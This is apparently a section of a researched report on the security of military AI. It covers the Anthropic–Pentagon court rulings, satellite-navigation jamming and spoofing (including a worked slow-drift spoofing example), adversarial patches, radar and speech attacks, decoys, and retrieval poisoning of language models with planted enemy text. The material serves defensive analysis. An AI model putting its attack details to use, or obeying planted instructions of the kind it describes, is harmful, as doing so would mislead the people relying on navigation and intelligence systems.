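On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. According to her order, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that the government had produced no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a vulnerability, and had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. She read the law as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

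Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) identifies as 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Challenges under that law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, where three judges refused in April to suspend the designation. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The lawyers also argued about milder measures. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government said it had to act quickly, and Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from it.

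On 25 September, the appeals court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude in its systems posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

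The two courts applied different laws and also seem to have expected different amounts of proof. Lin looked for a reason to think that this company would tamper with its model. The appeals court thought it enough that the secretary had reasonable support for seeing a risk in a technology that nobody can fully inspect. That reasoning could apply to any supplier of a large language model, since all such models are hard to inspect.

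On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Replacing a model

The Pentagon hasn't waited for the courts. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by around the start of September. Vincent reported that, as of 10 September, most of the classified work had moved and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

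Although this was a planned change of supplier, it gives an idea of how long a military would need to recover from a corrupted model. Staff could switch off a model the day they found a backdoor, but moving all the work that depended on it to another model could take half a year.

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic, and the Pentagon now uses several. Staff can switch suppliers if one turns out to be hostile or careless, and they can give two models the same task and investigate any disagreement. Using several suppliers gives less protection against poisoned web pages, because the big developers all collect text from much of the same public web. A few hundred documents that got through their filters could end up in the training data of more than one model.

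## Does encryption protect AI that finds its way?

A model that has not been tampered with and runs on a secure computer can still get its position wrong if the signals it navigates by are false. Encryption makes satellite signals hard for an enemy to forge. But it can't stop jamming, only partly protects against genuine signals that an enemy rebroadcasts, and doesn't help when a drone navigates using images of the ground.

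### How a receiver finds its position

Every navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive, usually 65 to 85 thousandths of a second for GPS, and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. The receiver's own clock is much cheaper, and if it is wrong by a millionth of a second, every distance is wrong by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i it has the equation

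ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, x the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. Position has three coordinates, which with b makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

The receiver tells the satellites apart by their codes, long strings of ones and zeros unique to each satellite. It generates a copy of a code and slides it along the incoming signal until the two match. The codes of civilian signals are public, so anyone can build a receiver.

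Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) gives the typical strength of a GPS signal as −127.5 dBm, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt transmitter ten kilometres away would be roughly 13,000 times as strong. Receivers can pick a code out of noise much stronger than the signal, but only up to a limit. Jamming means broadcasting enough noise on the same frequency to exceed that limit.

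In spoofing, the attacker broadcasts imitations of the satellites' signals, strong enough to drown out the real ones and timed so that the receiver calculates a false position. Motallebighomi and colleagues write that equipment costing less than $100 can spoof civilian receivers. A jammed receiver normally stops giving a position, which at least warns the crew, but a spoofed receiver keeps giving a false position.

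### What encrypted signals prevent

Military satellite signals use codes generated with a secret key. An attacker without the key can't predict the code, so they can't build a signal that matches the receiver's copy. *On the Optimal Spoofing Attack and Countermeasure in Satellite Navigation Systems* (2023) calls this the most reliable way to limit access to the signals.

Civilian protection is weaker. Europe's Galileo satellites add authentication tags to the data they broadcast, but the vast majority of receivers can't check them, according to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025). A newer Galileo service also protects the code. When *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (2026) appeared in September, only two satellites transmitted the service, and a receiver could pick up at most one of them at a time. With one satellite,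 a receiver that already knows its position can check the time, but a receiver can't find its position. These gaps affect armed forces too, because cheap drones and chartered cargo ships often carry civilian receivers.

Encryption does not protect against jamming, because a jammer can drown out the navigation signal without imitating it. Some military receivers have antennas that cancel out signals from the jammer's direction, which forces the enemy to use more power or move the jammer closer.

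An enemy can also pick up genuine signals with an antenna and retransmit them at higher power, a technique engineers call meaconing. As with any replayed message, the code and any authentication tag are still valid. Rebroadcasting delays every satellite's signal by the same amount, which changes b in the equation above but not x. The target therefore computes the position of the enemy's antenna instead of its own, and its computed clock error may suddenly jump. *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations* (2020) points out that a receiver can detect such a jump.

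Motallebighomi and colleagues built a more flexible version. Their equipment separated the satellites' signals and delayed each by a different amount, so the target computed whatever position they chose. In tests, they shifted a receiver's computed position by almost 4,000 kilometres without changing the content of any message. They used signals without authentication because commercial receivers couldn't yet check authentication, and they assumed the target made no other checks for spoofing.

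Their method relies on public codes to separate the satellites' signals. Encrypted codes make that much harder, so an enemy facing a military receiver is mostly limited to rebroadcasting all the signals together. Encryption doesn't rule out finer control, however. *On the Optimal Spoofing Attack and Countermeasure in Satellite Navigation Systems* also describes attacks that estimate a protected signal as it arrives and rebuild it in real time.

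### Interference in 2026

From 21 to 23 November 2026, aircraft and monitoring services detected much more GPS interference than usual around Stockholm. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) also lists problems near Gotland, the Åland Islands, Helsinki and Tallinn. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) reports that a map for 22 November marks areas over the Baltic where more than 10 per cent of aircraft had trouble. Katola also describes a Finnair flight that had to climb again when interference disrupted its approach to Kuopio, Finland. It switched to a different approach and landed on time.

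The Swedish transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause, such as a solar storm, but blamed no country. A Danish naval officer pointed mainly to Russia. An analyst pointed to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off, which is compatible with the officer's explanation.

That weekend was unusual even for the Baltic, where jamming has become almost normal since 2022, according to Andersen's *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden* (2026). In June, BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported hundreds of disturbances in Latvian airspace. Parsonson's *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (2026) reports that Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications recorded significant disruption at Gdańsk on almost two-thirds of days in the first half of August.

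Interference in the Gulf has risen and fallen during the war with Iran. On 7 August, UKMTO, a British office that relays security warnings to merchant ships, said reports of interference were below their March peak and judged physical attacks the greater concern (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). Interference was still recurring on 24 September, according to JMIC (2026), a maritime information centre. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that by 17 November, jamming around the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Only about 30 ships a day were passing through the strait in late September, so the figure of 1,000 probably includes ships at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf.

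Figures for Ukraine are harder to find. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists GPS jamming among the factors that shape combat there but doesn't measure it. Maps like the one of the Baltic depend on reports from aircraft, and airliners haven't flown over Ukraine since February 2022.

Nearly all these figures come from civilian ships, aircraft and monitoring stations. They show that interference can cover large areas and last for months, but they don't measure its effect on encrypted military receivers.

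### Finding the way without satellites

A vehicle that loses its satellite signals can compare its surroundings with a stored map. In camera-based systems, software searches a satellite map for areas that resemble the current picture, then lines up the details to get a position. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) describes such a system that needs only a downward-facing camera and public satellite images. *SWA-PF* (2025) reports errors under 9 metres with a single low-resolution satellite image. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) describes a method that matches the shapes of buildings to a map of their outlines and needs no satellite photographs.

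AI can navigate without a network because the map and the model can both be on board. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells AI software for such conditions, explains that a drone that loses its link can keep navigating but no longer gets new instructions or information from outside.

Drones can also find their position from the heights of buildings and trees. Germany's innovation agency SPRIN-D held a contest at an airbase in Bavaria in which drones had to follow a 9-kilometre course below 25 metres without satellite navigation. Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) won, and describe their system in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*. Their drone measured its surroundings with a laser scanner and matched the edges of tall objects to a public height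 map. In two of the six contest flights they list, map matching made the position estimate one or two metres worse, which is within the uncertainty of the team's reconstruction of the true path.

The other teams did much worse. Of the nine, six never flew autonomously for more than 100 metres, and two drifted too far to reach more than two waypoints. Some had tried to match camera pictures to satellite images, which was highly unreliable so close to the ground.

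A third kind of map shows how underground rocks change the Earth's magnetic field. These changes are roughly 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, compared with a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. The Australian company Q-CTRL matched measurements of them to public maps, using a van in November 2024 and a light aircraft in February 2025. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with those of a high-grade inertial system. The table gives some of these results alongside those of the drone contest.

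| Test | Distance | Error without map matching | Error with map matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, heights of objects (Werner and colleagues) | 0.9–1.4 km | 8–53 m | 6–11 m |
| Aircraft, magnetic map, airspeed sensor (Muradoğlu and colleagues) | 365 km | 19,313 m | 515 m |
| Aircraft, magnetic map, full velocity data (Muradoğlu and colleagues) | 365 km | 319 m | 22 m |
| Aircraft above 15,000 feet, magnetic map, airspeed sensor (Muradoğlu and colleagues) | 300 km | 40,000 m | 2,000 m |
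| Van, magnetic map (Muradoğlu and colleagues) | 18 km | 1,200 m | 180 m |

The 22-metre result is the least relevant to jamming, because the system was also receiving its velocity in three dimensions. Without satellites it would have only an airspeed sensor, and its errors would be about 500 to 2,000 metres. That accuracy is enough to keep a transport aircraft on course but not to land it. The trials also took place over land, whereas magnetic variations are often smaller at sea and public maps cover the oceans poorly.

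Nobody was trying to mislead the navigation systems in any of these tests. Ukrainian forces have used the V-BAT drone under Russian jamming, which suggests that navigation without satellites can work in a war, but there seem to be no public figures for its accuracy there.

### When the surroundings are the input

An enemy who can't reach the drone's computer may still control the ground the drone flies over. Shelling flattens buildings, engineers cut down trees, and smoke hides both. Much of this isn't meant to disrupt navigation, but it still makes the stored map wrong. The contest winners' system ignored height differences of less than 5 metres, so a parked lorry wouldn't have affected it, but a demolished house might have.

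Magnetic navigation is probably the hardest of the three to manipulate, since an enemy would have to change the field over a wide area. Its weak point is the map. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) compares two maps of the same area in Canada. One had an error of about 3 nanotesla, and the other, a rough map built for a stress test, had an error of about 20 nanotesla. The larger error is enough to hide many of the variations that the system navigates by.

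Researchers have attacked visual navigation mostly in computer tests. Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, tested models that find the stored picture most like the camera's current view. They used the fast gradient sign method, the attack that fooled the toy truck detector, on 3,876 pictures from a drive through Oxford. The model they built the attack on placed 86.2 per cent of the pictures within 3 metres of the right spot before the attack and 24.5 per cent after it. Its average error rose from 2.9 metres to 353.5 metres.

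The attack transferred only partly to three other models, whose success rates fell from 71.1 to 60.2 per cent, from 68.0 to 45.6 and from 84.8 to 67.9. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because Malone and colleagues altered the image files directly and used the true locations to design the changes, and an enemy on the ground could do neither.

In separate tests, the same team altered the numbers that the models calculate from each picture. Random values had little effect. Values copied from the stored reference pictures did the most damage, so an enemy benefits from having the vehicle's map. Keeping the map secret would help, but systems that use public satellite images can't do that.

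Physical attacks are closer to what an enemy could do. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) cites an experiment by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who put patterned patches at fixed points along a route. The patches badly distorted a camera-based estimate of the distance travelled, both in simulation and in the real world. *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks* (2022) tested a patch on a billboard at a road junction, but only in a simulated city. A patch of that size would fill very little of the view from a high-flying drone, so these results apply better to ground vehicles and low flights. There seems to be no public report of such an attack on a military vehicle in combat, although jamming is routine there.

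### A drift too slow to reject

The filter that combines satellite signals with data from other sensors also rejects readings that look wrong. Suppose a filter predicts a drone's position once a second from the inertial sensors, which for simplicity make no errors. If the satellite reading is more than 15 metres from the prediction, the filter rejects it. Otherwise the filter moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards the reading.

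A crude spoofer shifts the signal by 500 metres at once. The filter rejects the reading, and the estimate stays correct.

A patient spoofer shifts the signal by 1 metre in the first second, 2 metres in the next, and so on. The first difference is 1 metre, and the filter corrects by 0.1 metres, which leaves 0.9. The false signal then moves another metre, so the second difference is 1.9 metres and the third is 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71. In general, if dₖ is the difference at update k,

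dₖ₊₁ = 0.9 × dₖ + 1

The difference stops growing at 10 metres, because a correction of one tenth is then 1 metre, the same as the signal's drift between updates. That is below the 15-metre limit, so the filter accepts every reading. After 600 updates, or ten minutes, the signal is 600 metres off, and the estimate, 9 metres behind it, is about 590 metres off.

The fastest steady drift this filter would accept is 1.5 metres per update. At 2 metres per update, the difference would grow towards 20 metres, and the filter would reject the fourteenth reading, when the estimate was only about 13 metres off. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) proves a more general version of this trade-off, in which a slower drift is harder to detect but takes longer to do harm. Encrypted signals make such a drift much harder to produce, because an enemy who rebroadcasts them all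 together can only make the target report the position of the enemy's own antenna.

A camera that matches the ground to a map can expose the drift, because false satellite signals don't affect what it photographs. Suppose the camera's positions are usually accurate to 10 metres, and an alarm sounds when they differ from the filter's estimate by more than 30. The estimate is 30 metres wrong after 39 updates, so the alarm sounds at about that point. Slowing the drift to 0.1 metres per update delays the alarm to about 309 updates, but the estimate is still only about 30 metres wrong by then, because the camera's errors don't build up over time.

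Inertial sensors are a weaker check because their errors build up. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites an earlier method that took 15 seconds to detect a fairly obvious drift of 5 metres per second, and another that took three minutes to detect spoofing. Stricter limits would catch a drift sooner but cause more false alarms. In one experiment in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), three phones reliably detected strong spoofing by comparing satellite and inertial readings, but the same warning values also rose when reception was weak or signals bounced off the surroundings.

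The camera is an independent check only if its software searches the map without using the filter's position estimate. Software that saves computing time by searching near the current estimate could follow a drifting estimate into the wrong area. Even an independent camera can't show whether the camera or the satellite signal is wrong, because altered landmarks would set off the same alarm as a false signal. A third source, such as a magnetic map, could show which is wrong if it is accurate enough.

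## Can an enemy fool intelligence AI through what it observes?

Intelligence models, like drones' navigation cameras, depend on input that the enemy partly controls. An enemy can paint a vehicle, distort a radio call or write a false document, and the other side's sensors and staff will bring these into the isolated network. Published tests suggest that printed patterns rarely hide vehicles from aircraft. Distorted sound and planted text take less skill and have worked better, although nearly all the evidence for them comes from laboratories and civilian systems.

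*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) reports the most detailed public tests of such attacks. In its scenario, American forces search for one valuable enemy object using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted speech. There is too much data for people to search, so models search it and analysts review what the models flag. The enemy wants to keep the object hidden but is outside the network, so it can change only physical objects and its own transmissions.

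In this arrangement, a missed object does more harm than a false alarm. If the model marks a barn as a launcher, an analyst will look at it, but no analyst may ever look at a launcher the model missed.

### What secrecy is worth

An air gap helps keep a model's design and parameters secret. To measure how much this secrecy matters, Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories such as ships and dogs. The classifier labelled 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, the calculation that fooled the toy truck detector. Except in the white-box case, where the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attacker had to train a substitute model and rely on transfer, meaning that pictures altered to fool the substitute would also fool the original.

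| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% | 65 |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% | 63 |
| The design only | 15% | 58 |
| The training data only | 16% | 57 |
| None of these | 18% | 55 |

Even the least informed attacker left the classifier little better than random guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time. Complete secrecy reduced the 65-point loss of accuracy by only 10 points. When the team blurred the uninformed attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

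The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The pictures in CIFAR-10 are very uniform, and the team suspected that this made the substitute unusually similar to the target. The attacker could also change every pixel, which normally requires access to the image file. Isolation makes such files hard to reach, and on this evidence, restricting access to them protects a model far more than keeping its design secret.

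The team also tried two defences. First, they split the training data into three, built a model from each part, and kept two models in reserve in case somebody stole the first. The smaller training sets made the models weaker, and their accuracy under the uninformed attack was 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the single model. Second, they scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker couldn't copy. This made the attacks less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent.

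### A Jeep in the desert

An enemy who can't alter image files has to alter the scene. The RAND team tested this with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to disrupt a detection model. They adapted a standard detector to three kinds of picture and designed patches with full knowledge of each version. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, gives the technical details.

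They first pasted the patches into pictures digitally. The table shows each detector's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there. The random patch shows how much of the drop comes just from covering part of the picture.

| Pictures the detector learned from | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
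|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Low-flying drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The satellite detector was poor to begin with, so its result means little. The drone detector's precision collapsed, but its average recall, which measures how many real objects a model finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. It still found nearly all the vehicles, but the patch also created many false detections. Hartnett and colleagues describe the patch as a kind of decoy and point out that putting one on a vehicle makes little sense if the aim is to hide it.

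For the physical test, a drone filmed a Jeep Wrangler, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), as it drove around a property in the Californian desert. The team fixed patches to the Jeep, including one 4 feet square on its roof, and laid others along its route.

The team's two accounts of the result differ in emphasis. The main report describes some effect at low altitude. In one example from 100 feet, the detectors marked the Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared above roughly that height. The technical paper reports that the team could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. Both can be true, because a Jeep detected as two objects is not hidden. The patches stopped confusing the detectors above roughly 100 feet, and they did not hide the Jeep at any height.

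The patches failed partly because of their size. The team designed one to cover 160 by 160 pixels of a satellite picture in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale the patch should have been 48 metres wide, but they printed it 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times too small. The patches were very sensitive to changes in size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 per cent of its intended size eliminated its effect.

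The main report concludes that an enemy would need patches at least as big as football fields, which would limit the method to stationary targets. An American football field is about 49 metres wide, close to the satellite patch's intended size. But the team chose a size of 160 pixels when they designed the patch and didn't look for the smallest pattern that would fool a detector.

The camera's height matters less than how much ground each pixel covers. A 1.2-metre patch designed to fool the AI fills only 16 pixels of a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, too few to hold a detailed pattern. A powerful lens on a high-flying aircraft might record the same patch in hundreds of pixels. The extra detail would help analysts, but it would also make the patch more likely to work.

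### Patches that worked on real cars

A year before RAND published, Du, Chen and colleagues reduced a detector's scores in footage shot from more than 100 feet up (*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, 2021). They put printed patches measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roofs of three cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet).

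In the side street, the roof patches cut the detector's average scores to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. In the car park, the scores fell to 21, 51 and 75 per cent, depending on the car and the light. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, the detector misses the car when its score falls to 25 per cent of normal (0.23) but still finds it at 75 per cent (0.68).

Du and colleagues tested their patches under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. They had the detector's parameters, and they designed each patch using photographs of the street or car park where they would test it, taken from the same height. Their physical test also had no random patches for comparison. In their digital tests, random patches cut detection scores by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, compared with 71 and 88 per cent for designed patches. Some of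 the physical effect may therefore have come from covering the roof, which a tarpaulin would also do.

The results of the two tests are consistent if a patch works only when its designer knows the model, the place and the viewing distance. An enemy outside an isolated network will rarely know all three. The enemy's best chance is probably at a fixed site that satellites photograph from predictable angles, if the detector analysing the images is built on a public model.

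### What later tests add

Research since 2022 has mostly strengthened RAND's doubts about patches. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals using only colours their printer could reproduce. They tested the decals in simulated aerial pictures on models that outline vehicles and models that draw boxes around them.

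Against one of the outlining models, with the camera pointing almost straight down, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time at 19 to 30 metres. The rate fell to 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent at 40 to 50, and 4 per cent at 50 to 63. The models that draw boxes were harder to fool. Against them, the designed decal never outperformed an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

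The same study found that decals worked better when designed for a known view. Printable decals, each designed for one particular picture, fooled the outlining model in all 24 pictures tried. An enemy who doesn't control the camera needs a single decal designed to work for every vehicle and height, and that kind succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures.

Shrestha and colleagues then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying height. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the test can't rule out the 12.1 per cent that the simulation predicted. It is also weak evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

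Recent papers contain less physical evidence than they first appear to. The physical results in Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom their table credits. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless count that paper as independent support. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars for its "real-world" test of vehicle camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) offers patterns that look more like ordinary military camouflage as a tool for testing detectors, and explicitly does not claim that they would hide anything physically. The 2021 car tests and the 2022 Jeep test still seem to be the main public tests on full-size vehicles filmed from the air.

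It is also hard to make a model classify a hostile object as harmless by using a patch. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats. A pattern designed with full knowledge of the detector made it miss 18 to 23 per cent of the boats it had previously found. Against a model the attacker had not used in the design, the figure was 5 to 8 per cent. No pattern made a detector label a hostile boat as a harmless one. The paper treats ordinary disguise, such as making an attack boat look like a harmless vessel, as the more serious threat.

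### Once every 3.3 seconds

RAND had a further reason to doubt that patches could hide a moving vehicle. Suppose a patch fools the detector in 99 per cent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues thought this was often enough for good software to track it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would travel about 46 metres between detections.

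The calculation relies on the assumption, stated in an endnote to the report, that errors in different frames are unrelated. In *Adversarial AI*, Hinton (2023) repeats the figure without mentioning this assumption and describes it as an experimental result, although it was calculated from a hypothetical success rate.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. Suppose a patch works in 99 per cent of frames. If the detector's errors were unrelated from frame to frame, a vehicle's chance of escaping detection for ten seconds, or 300 frames, would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 per cent. At the other extreme, if the result depended entirely on the angle and light of a particular flight, the detector would miss the vehicle throughout 99 per cent of flights, however long they lasted.

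Reality is somewhere in between. If conditions changed enough to matter every five seconds, the detector would find the vehicle in one five-second period out of 100, or about once every eight minutes. A drone that circles its target gets more varied views than one that hovers, so it has a better chance of detecting a vehicle despite its patch. But no physical test has come close to a 99 per cent success rate, so the weakness in this estimate doesn't make the patches reliable.

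### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. It works at night, and paint makes little difference to it. Zhang and colleagues instead tested corner reflectors, which are made of three metal plates joined at right angles. A corner reflector sends a radar pulse back towards its source, so it shows up as a bright spot in the picture. Corner reflectors are cheap and portable, and one a foot wide can reflect as strongly as a much larger object.

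Researchers trained a detector on radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle and calculated how a reflector would look in them. Reflectors placed on the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, while reflectors placed at random had no measurable effect. When the researchers retrained the detector on pictures containing reflectors, this score recovered to 56 per cent.

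They concluded that reflectors were a poor way to hide, because a bright spot attracts attention and the defender can retrain the detector. But retraining only helps once somebody has noticed the problem, and a detector gives no warning when it misses a vehicle. They also don't report whether the retrained detector began to mistake empty reflectors for vehicles. If it did, the enemy could scatter reflectors as decoys.

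No one placed a real reflector in front of a real radar for this test. *SAIPAS* (2025), itself a simulation study, reports that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on radar image recognition as of late 2025. An enemy with a suitable transmitter could also send false echoes that make invented objects appear in the radar image. This would deceive human analysts as well as AI, but the enemy would have to track the radar accurately.

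### Speech

RAND found AI easiest to fool when it processed speech. Zhang and colleagues took recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, altered them in four ways, and played them to a public model that identifies who is talking.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate, the "slow" attack | 32% |

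The Carlini-Wagner attack adds faint noise calculated from a model's parameters. The other changes need no knowledge of the model. One is to lower the sampling rate, which is the number of measurements of the sound recorded each second. A cut of just 10 per cent made identification significantly worse, although people couldn't hear the difference.

The comparison is a little unfair because the Carlini-Wagner attack was designed to fool software that turns speech into text, which it did very well. The RAND team altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that the software wrote "continue forward", while a listener heard nothing wrong. The attack failed when the recording was played aloud and sent by radio, because ordinary noise drowned out the noise the attack had added. The team also cited a newer method, FAKEBOB, which needs no access to the model's parameters and succeeded in 70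 to 100 per cent of tests played through the air. Those tests took place in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone.

Crude changes are more useful to an enemy outside the network because a radio operator can make them before transmitting, and the other side's interception equipment will deliver the altered speech to the model. Staff can defend against this fairly simply by training the model on recordings at many sampling rates, or by converting everything to the lowest rate first. Zhang and colleagues were also able to distinguish the crudely altered recordings from normal ones by their statistical properties.

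### Several sensors and many decoys

A patch designed to fool a camera does not affect radar or intercepted speech. RAND therefore recommended combining sensors, as did a December 2025 article on The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website. In the study of disguised boats, a boat that the camera missed still appeared on radar, and the mismatch exposed it.

Combining sensors works only if they fail separately. Suppose each of three sensors misses an object 20 per cent of the time and the system follows the majority. If the misses are unrelated, the system misses the object in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent of cases. If the three sensors always fail together, from a single cause such as bad weather or a well-built shelter, it misses the object in 20 per cent of cases.

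RAND illustrated the problem with a civilian accident. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It had detected her, but it combined the information too poorly to predict that she would cross the car's path.

RAND studied hiding and deliberately left out decoys, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to them. With decoys, an enemy can exploit the shortage of analysts that made the models necessary. Suppose analysts can check 200 flagged objects a day, and the models normally flag 50 real launchers and 100 false alarms, so the analysts can check them all. If the enemy sets out 450 convincing decoys, the models flag 600 objects, and analysts who check 200 of them at random will see only about 17 of the 50 real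 launchers.

Zhang and colleagues note that decoys give the defender examples to train on. These help, but only if the sensor can record some difference between a decoy and the real thing. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. As far as is known, people chose those targets, so the case shows that decoys can work, but not that AI is especially vulnerable to them.

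The study also left out what it called digital delivery, meaning changes to data on its way to the model, because the team reasoned that an enemy inside the network could do worse. But in their technical paper, Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could alter images between the service that collects them and the one that processes them. This risk applies to commercial satellite images.

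### Text that the enemy writes

Intelligence staff deliberately collect the enemy's words. Captured papers, intercepted messages, foreign news sites and social media posts often come from people with a reason to mislead. A guard that checks files entering an isolated network has no basis for blocking an ordinary paragraph of Russian or Arabic that is false or contains an instruction for a language model.

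A common way for such text to reach a model is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. The software first turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. It does the same with the analyst's question and compares the two:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list and p the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers in each list. Suppose the question "Which bridges can carry tanks?" becomes (3, 4). A genuine patrol report that mostly discusses roads becomes (4, 3) and scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An enemy leaflet that repeats the question's wording becomes (3, 4) and scores 1. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but the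 calculation is the same. If the software passes on only the five best passages, five planted ones can push out all the genuine reports.

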